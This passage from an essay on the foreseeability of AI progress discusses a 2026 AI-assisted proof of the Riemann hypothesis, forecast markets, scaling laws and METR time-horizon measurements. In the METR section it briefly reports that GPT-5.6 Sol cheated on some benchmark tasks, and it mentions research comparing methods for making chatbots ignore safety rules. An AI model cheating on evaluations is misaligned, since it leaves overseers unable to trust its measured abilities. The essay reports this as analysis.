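The Metaculus dates overstate how wrong active forecasters were. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts. Suppose three people who last looked at the question two years ago said 2050, 2055 and 2060, and two who follow the news say 2028 and 2029. The median is 2050, which neither of the two who follow the news believes. Metaculus reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by giving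 more weight to recent forecasts. Mowshowitz assumes that the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026.

This doesn't explain Tao's forecast of 2050, because he made it after the October manuscripts and few people knew the subject better. In a March interview quoted by Williams, he had said that mathematicians prize such problems because they are "pretty sure" that solving them takes a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. An expert who reasons like this looks for a path from existing methods to the proof, finds none and concludes that the proof is far off. Maynard reasoned in much the same way in August, and he may well have been right that Claude's method would not lead anywhere near a proof of the hypothesis. But he didn't account for how quickly the same kind of model might find a different method. The August experiment provided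 some evidence on this, because after 650 failures the model had produced an idea that impressed a leading specialist.

Alpöge published a timeline with his proof. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI publicly announced a result related to an argument by the mathematician Stepanov that settles an easier analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the proof of the general version.

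On 6 October the Stepanov result was one item among hundreds, and nobody knew until later that it mattered more than the others. To conclude that the proof became foreseeable that day is to use knowledge of the outcome, just as Fischhoff's students did when they learned who had won in Nepal. Alpöge also wrote his timeline after he had succeeded, and he had no reason to list the routes that other people were trying without success.

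A fairer test uses only what an outsider could count at the time. By 19 November, AI had solved one Millennium problem in the six months since its first well-known success. If that pace held and each of the five remaining problems was equally likely to be solved next, the Riemann hypothesis had about a 4% chance of being solved within 40 days and a 33% chance within a year. Counting from the Olympiad gold of July 2025 instead lowers the one-year chance to 14%. An outsider also had reason to adjust these estimates up for the ⅜ result and down for the problem's reputation for difficulty.

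By this reckoning, it became possible during the autumn for the public to foresee that a proof would come within a year or so, but not that it would come by the end of November. The LEAP superforecasters, who according to Williams gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, look cautious rather than foolish.

Insiders had information that outsiders lacked. On 17 November, Metaculus showed a forecast of 2035 for something that had happened the day before. Alpöge wasn't the only one who knew, since he had discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Torres also cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who observed that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work. To predict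 the date, outsiders would have needed to know that a number theorist inside a leading laboratory was spending his time this way, and how it was going.

One outsider, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, came close to forecasting the result. At a dinner on the evening of 19 November, someone asked him how much longer an AI would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and whether it would still take several years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already confined the zeros to within ⅜ of the critical line. He wrote this account from memory after hearing the news, but only a day later, and there were witnesses. His answer was not quite a forecast, since it fits a 5% chance of a proof within a year as well as a 50% chance. But his reason was public and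 specific, and it was the right evidence to cite.

In the comments under Aaronson's post, a reader who signs as "Fan of the Blog" says that he had repeatedly predicted the proof and had bet another reader a penny that it would come by the end of 2027. His old messages should still be on the blog for anyone to check, which makes this better than most claims of foresight, although he came forward because he had won.

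### Easier than expected?

People offered explanations within hours. Häggström describes one suggestion, that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, granted the point and replied that finding "radically more efficient AI algos" might then be easier than expected too.

The suggestion is partly right, because an early proof is evidence about the problem as well as the machine, and a forecaster should revise their estimates of both. If the problem had turned out to have a two-page solution that everyone had overlooked, the proof would be weak evidence of AI's ability to do other hard things. The actual proof doesn't look like that. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern developments in two of the most demanding areas of number theory. Alpöge wrote that it needed far more mathematics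 than he had imagined as a student. He also expects others to simplify it massively, and if they do, more people will say that the problem was easy all along.

"Easy" may also mean different things for people and machines. An argument that draws on fifty years of number theory is hard for a person, who can master only part of that literature, and easier for a model that has read all of it. The problem could therefore have been easier for AI than its history suggested, since that history only records people's attempts. Williams raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Soares's reply assumes that AI research is similar enough to those subjects for the ability to carry over. One proof can't establish that, though it is awkward for anyone who assumes the opposite.

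Mowshowitz quotes a stronger argument from Yudkowsky. After the earlier results, a sceptic could still say that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. A company that tries many problems and announces the ones it solves will always seem to have chosen well. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance, over decades, as the result to watch for. For the same reason, we have more grounds to trust a forecaster if we chose them before knowing their results.

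Surprise faded quickly. Aaronson's nine-year-old son said he wasn't even surprised. A week after the announcement, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, was already comparing the proof to "Move 37", the 2016 AlphaGo move that startled professional Go players and later became the standard symbol of machines overtaking people.

### A forecast of 0.05%

Some people who follow AI forecasts were more amused by Claude's own prediction. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a Claude model gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within a 40-day window and called any answer above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

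The 0.05% figure is roughly what one gets from the problem's age alone. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and 40 days is 0.07% of that. To answer 0.05%, a forecaster has to treat the autumn of 2026 like any other forty days since 1859. Counting recent successes gives about 4%, which is eighty times higher. An event with odds of 1 in 2,000 might happen by chance, but nothing in the record of 2026 justified such confidence that this one would not. If a rival had said 4%, the outcome would be evidence in the rival's favour by eighty to one.

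When told what had happened, the model wrote that its biggest mistake was not considering why anyone was asking. People rarely ask whether a famous problem will be solved in the next few weeks unless they have heard something. That is a good lesson for forecasters in general, although the model drew it in hindsight.

AI forecasters usually do better than this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that chance could easily explain. As with the superforecasters and the language benchmarks, forecasters with a good general record still missed a breakthrough.

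### The P versus NP market

After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, attention moved to P versus NP. Traders on a real-money prediction market had given that problem about a 5% chance of being resolved before 2028. Within a week of the proof, the price was above 50%. Mowshowitz called the new price an overreaction but said the old one had been too low.

A big jump in the price was justified. Suppose traders had put the chance at 1 in 12 that AI was about to become able to solve almost anything in mathematics. Suppose also that P versus NP had a 60% chance of being solved before 2028 in that case, and no chance otherwise, which gives the old price of 5%. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was twenty times as likely with such an AI coming as without one, the 1 in 12 rises to 65% and the price should rise to 39%. For the price to reach 50%, the proof would have to be 55 times as likely.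 These inputs are invented, but they show that one event can reasonably multiply a small probability several times, and that reaching 50% needs strong assumptions.

The prices for other dates are better evidence of overreaction, because they were inconsistent with each other. Traders put the chance that the problem would be solved and the solution verified within the next 37 days at 16%, which Mowshowitz thought too high. He thought the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense. Traders who believe that a problem has an even chance of being solved within about 13 months should be very confident that it will be solved within eight years. They seem to have rushed to buy the nearest dates and neglected the rest, as one might expect in a small market just after a shock.

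The two problems also differ, because an AI had published the ⅜ result six weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, whereas mathematicians have shown that several standard methods can't settle P versus NP. Mowshowitz's view that 5% had been too low deserves some caution, since by his own account he learned of the market only after the price had jumped.

When the contract settles, the outcome will be weaker evidence about which price was right than the winners are likely to suggest. If nobody solves P versus NP before 2028, that result will favour the old price over the new one by only about two to one, while a solution would favour the new price by ten to one.

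## Measured trends and what they predict

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a rule that continued the current trend did about as well as both experts and superforecasters. Machine learning has many trends to continue. They include inputs, such as hardware prices and training compute, and outputs, such as a model's error in predicting text or the length of the tasks it can complete. The input trends have the longest records, but people mostly want forecasts of outputs.

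### Hardware and training compute

Some of the first numerical forecasts of AI relied on the price of computation. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, then scaled up the result to estimate that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second. He extrapolated the long fall in hardware prices and expected a $10 million supercomputer of that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer of that speed by 2030.

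The hardware came early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed for $5.2 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was slightly faster. But nobody had a humanlike program to run on the 2003 machine. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but he had no similar curve for the much larger amount needed to produce one by training.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain about ten years sooner than Moravec did, because he thought the growth of computing power was itself speeding up. In 2020, graphics cards at that price were still more than a hundred times too slow. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test,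 in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He thought this ability depended on the hardware. Language models passed short versions of the test in 2025, so this prediction was about right even though his hardware forecast was far too optimistic.

Training compute depends on budgets as well as prices, which makes it harder to extrapolate. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it would have grown more than two-million-fold over the next six years, but it grew a few hundredfold at most. The last point on OpenAI's graph was AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for a 2017 program. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated from data on more than a hundred systems that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010.

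### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, data or compute. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

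*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *B* set how much error comes from a limited model and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those two parts shrink as *N* and *D* grow. From their fit, Hoffmann's team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

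Two DeepMind models that took roughly the same compute to train show how the formula works.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size (*A*/*N*ᵅ) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited data (*B*/*D*ᵝ) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted error (*L*) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

At the predicted errors, Gopher would give the right token a typical probability of 13.6%, and Chinchilla 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU's exam questions. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which together need a hundred times the compute, would only halve the part of Chinchilla's error that training can remove.

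Researchers were using measured trends to predict performance before large language models existed. In the early 1990s, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted power laws to small training runs so they could abandon a poor classifier before training it for weeks. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error followed power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the curves for language models over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute.

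Kaplan's team also concluded that someone with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. Gopher, built in line with the earlier advice, was four times too large. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI showed that the published constants in Hoffmann's 2022 formula fitted the original data poorly. Both teams had fitted smooth curves and were right that error would keep falling, but they disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data, which mattered more to anyone building a model.

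### Smooth error and sudden abilities

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone watching only the final score would see a useless model turn into a fairly good one, although its reliability per step had improved steadily. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the effect is usually milder.

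GPT-3's arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. They argued that developers could predict a large model's overall error well while knowing little about which abilities it would have. Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger ones had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

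Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* On a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When the team instead measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right answer, character by character, the scores improved smoothly as the models got larger. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

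The Stanford paper convincingly explains where many of the jumps came from. But people often care about the harsh score, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless. The smooth score helps forecasters only if they choose it before the jump and know how it converts into success on the whole task.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes using models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. The report also includes a task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 got nearly everything right. In that task, the model had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision regardless of how it turned out.

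Later evidence suggests that such successes are the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Paid work is even further removed from what scaling laws measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

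### How often do trends jump?

Extrapolation might fail to predict some breakthroughs because progress sometimes jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for such jumps in the history of technology and measured each by how many years early it came compared with the previous trend. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 42 in a single year, that was 21 years' worth of progress in one year, so the new record came 20 years early. The investigation called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate, one of at least 100 years large, and either kind substantial.

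Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Many depended on patchy records or a doubtful earlier trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted only the jumps that clearly departed from the earlier trend. That left ten large jumps, including the first atomic bombs, and five moderate ones in 37 trends.

These figures overstate how often technological progress jumps, because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies likely to contain jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts (2015), a page updated until 2021, calls the resulting rate at most "a loose upper bound". Some of the trends also run for centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year was small even in this sample.

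A result can be a breakthrough without being a jump in this sense. Results in the ImageNet contest had been improving by about two points a year, so the winning result of 2012 was only about four years early, well short of even a moderate jump. The measure also fails when the earlier trend is flat, as it was for the MATH benchmark before June 2022, because any improvement is then infinitely early.

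### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, as scores approach 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, proposed measuring models by the length of task they can complete, which has no such ceiling. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes.

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries the same task, usually six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the analysts fit a curve to the results, which has this form:

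ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *b* is 0.69, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours then has 4:1 odds of success on one-hour tasks, which is a probability of 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

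The original study found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend over three periods.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

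Part of the measured acceleration came from the change in the task set. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found independent signs that the acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, namely METR's horizons, the Capabilities Index and a mathematics index. The best fit gave reasoning models a separate line, which rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed acceleration lean towards programming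 and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

### The readings of 2026

The newest estimates are the least certain. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range from under 3 hours to over 12. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released about ten weeks after it and has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In early March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

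By May, METR was warning that time horizons measured above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5 that month on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

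METR responded with a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a time horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

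### The choice in early 2025

In February 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's chart already showed signs that progress had sped up in 2024, but these came from only a few models. A forecaster could have continued the seven-month doubling and predicted a horizon of 3.3 hours a year later. A four-month doubling would have given 8 hours, and the 89-day doubling that METR later calculated would have given 17.

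Either trend was a reasonable choice. The older one was based on six years of data and had held through several changes in how developers built models. The faster one coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which gave it a plausible cause, but a few good releases close together can make any trend look steeper. The faster progress might also have been a one-off gain from a new training method.

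Halfway through the year, the evidence favoured a rate between the two trends. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated that the horizon's doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by that August was a real possibility, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Todd also often chose an intermediate figure that year.

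Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every three months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was above the older trend.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing the same choice that January. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, to allow for faster progress, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later she thought the forecast was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's November reading of about a working week, or 40 hours, was near the top of her range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

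### What a longer horizon means

Critics mostly accept that AI time horizons have risen steeply, but dispute what they measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more, although both are tenfold gains.

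*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) takes this further and argues that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units. If so, we can say whether a particular measure is growing exponentially, but not whether ability itself is. This is a serious problem for sweeping claims about the shape of progress, but it matters less for a forecast that METR's measure will pass a given number of hours by a given date.

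The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The growth rate would be less reliable if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which outsiders cannot check.

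The gap between benchmark results and actual performance may be largest in office work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it times people who are new to the work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the Capabilities Index with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

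The size of this gap partly reflects the 80% threshold. If a quarter of the tasks in an office are badly explained or impossible with the tools provided, no model can succeed on 80% of them at any length. METR removes such tasks. The 26.7 hours is also an estimate from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. But the slower growth is harder to explain, because impossible tasks were presumably as common in June as in October. Anyone using METR's line to forecast when AI will replace software engineers has to make an assumption about this gap, which the line provides no evidence on.

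Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have begun to use other curves for this reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the excess of uplift over one, which is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, and coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

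The starting uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4, while a METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. With the other two numbers unchanged, a start of 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and a start of 1.04 delays it to the spring of 2030. Lifland and colleagues are encouraged that forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

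### The curve that continued

In hindsight, the faster trend looks like the obvious choice for early 2025, and news reports are already making it look more obvious than it was. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, when the original figure was seven months. They probably confused it with later versions of the chart, but a reader would conclude that anyone who expected slower progress had ignored the published trend.

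With several curves to choose from, someone can make almost any outcome look predictable after the fact. The three doubling times gave forecasts of 3.3, 8 and 17 hours for February 2026, and nearly any reading from 2 to 25 hours would have been within a factor of 1.5 of one of them.

Trends that stopped are easier to forget than trends that continued. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 processor design to eventually reach clock speeds of 10 gigahertz, which would have continued a long, steep rise. Heat became a problem, and the Pentium 4 never reached 4 gigahertz. People still cite the falling price of computation as the trend that made modern AI foreseeable, partly because it continued.

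Even careful tests allow this kind of selection. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves without the later data, and chose in advance to judge them mainly on predictions six months ahead. But its researchers wrote the list of curves in 2026. Some of the fits used only data from before September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, and a forecaster at that time would hardly have proposed a separate line for reasoning models. The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have picked the right curve beforehand.

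The apparent trend also depends on which points are plotted. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models several times, once with only public models and once with only the largest. Different selections can suggest a sudden jump, a steeper slope or a mix of the two.

To fix a curve before the new data exist, a forecaster would have to publish the measure, the models that count, the first date in the fit, the type of curve and a range for the result. They would also need rules for later corrections and especially for cheating, since GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon varied roughly 24-fold depending only on how cheating was treated.

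One such forecast would still prove little, because a person can publish ten and later mention only the best. A more informative test would register forecasts for every measure that meets a simple condition, such as having at least three years of data, and score them all against a forecast of no change. A forecaster who did this with both the long-run trend and the most recent one would learn after a few years which usually predicts better.

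Keeping the tasks fixed is the hardest part of this, because models outgrow them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, about as long as it takes to learn anything from a forecast. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it tested the new set on 14 models it had already measured on the old one. These shared results let forecasters convert a forecast from the old scale to the new one, provided someone publishes the conversion before checking whether the forecast came true.

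## Tests that hide the outcome from the judge

Dated forecasts and measured trends show what people expected or could have extrapolated. A more direct test of whether an outcome was foreseeable is to give a judge only the evidence that existed before some date and ask for a prediction of what happened next. The judge can be a person who has not heard the result, or a language model whose training data end before that date. If judges predict well, the evidence must have pointed to the outcome, but if they predict badly, the evidence may have been insufficient or the judges may have reasoned poorly.

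### Predicting which idea will work

Slovic and Fischhoff found that people are less surprised by an experiment's result once they know it. In *Predict science to improve science* (2019), the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed countering this by collecting forecasts of a study's results before anyone sees them. Readers who think a finding obvious can then check whether informed people expected it.

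Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran a similar test on AI research. They searched conference papers for pairs of competing methods, such as two ways to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The judge had to say which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after June 1, 2024, which they took as the end of GPT-4.1's training data.

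Researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), though chance could explain the difference. The system's 77% score on the full test is stronger evidence.

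Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the right method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have been a little better at picking the right method than its score suggests.

Earlier papers evidently contained usable evidence about which methods would win, even if specialists who spent nine minutes on a pair could not extract it. Nobody knows what that evidence was. The successful system outputs a verdict without reasons, and when Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to about 48%. They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which could not have been in any model's training data. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

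*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models and pairs from public leaderboards. In both tests, somebody had already thought of and tried the two ideas in each pair. The equivalent for 2012 would be to describe the winning ImageNet network to a judge and ask whether it would beat the runner-up, which is easier than foreseeing that anyone would build such a network.

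### Predicting what researchers will study

Other tests involve predicting where research will go next. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers. They linked two concepts if both appeared in the same paper's title or abstract. Competing programs received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and ranked unlinked pairs by how likely researchers were to link them by 2021.

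The score is the chance that a program ranks a random pair that papers later joined above a random pair that they did not. Guessing gives 50%. The best programs reached 93%, and over 99.5% for pairs that at least three papers later joined.

These figures overstate how useful the programs are, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs joined. Suppose 2% join, and the program's scores for pairs that join and pairs that don't follow bell curves of equal width. At 93%, if a list is long enough to include half the pairs that will join, nearly two-thirds of the pairs on it will not join. The best programs used features such as how many neighbours each concept had, so they probably learned mainly that busy topics get combined with other busy topics. The test also counts a new line the same whether the paper behind it transforms the field or nobody reads it. The list of concepts came from papers up to 2020,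 so a program making predictions from 2015 had access to terms that nobody had used yet.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models state their predictions in words. For 52 topics and 12 monthly cutoffs, a model read earlier papers and proposed up to five ideas. A second model looked for matches among papers from roughly the next four months. GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 49% of cases when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first summarized recent work in a paragraph. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, reached 95% with the same summaries.

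The small model probably did better because its forecasts were broader, not because it had more foresight. A broad idea has many chances to match when the average topic gains 313 papers in the period, though Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the model's advantage came from breadth. Under a loose rule, someone who predicted in 2016 that researchers would find "better ways for networks to handle long sentences" could claim the transformer as a success. *PreScience* (2026) includes a stricter task, which compares a prediction with one particular later paper.

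### How the answer leaks in

Backtesting means asking a judge about past events whose outcomes the testers already know, and it gives results in days instead of years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the judge can still learn the outcome.

A question can reveal its own outcome. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller could not yet know that it was no. A backtest run today on whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030 would have the same flaw. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered from the timing alone.

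People who write questions after the event also reveal what they know. One question in a set built from news reports was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. A historian who writes questions about 2012 will likewise think of image recognition and forget the fields where nothing happened.

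Search engines also leak later information, even when the tester restricts them to old pages. Some pages change after their stated date. One dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. The ranking can reflect later events too. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

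The hardest leak to prevent is from the model's own memory. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that once the answers are in the weights, cleaning the test data does not help. Stated cutoff dates are only a rough guide to what the training data contained. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When the testers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, although it might have inferred the date from earlier reports of the plan.

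*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studied models that read central-bank statements to predict the economy. A model trained on commentary from 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from a 2021 statement. One check is to compare versions of the same model with different training cutoffs and see whether each does better on outcomes its training could have included. But a single year offered too few mixed outcomes to show whether a model remembered particular quarters. This problem is likely to be worse for machine-learning breakthroughs, which are rarer than quarters.

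Paleka and colleagues also warn that models may copy human forecasts. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a model can repeat the odds from those bets. Copying makes it hard to compare models fairly with human forecasters. It is less of a problem when testing whether an event was foreseeable, because odds published before the event were part of the evidence available at the time.

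Testers can close some of these gaps by using only questions that could be settled by now whatever the outcome, and by leaving a few months between the model's cutoff and the first event. Paleka and colleagues admit they have no proof that the leaks inflated any published result.

### Models that have read only old text

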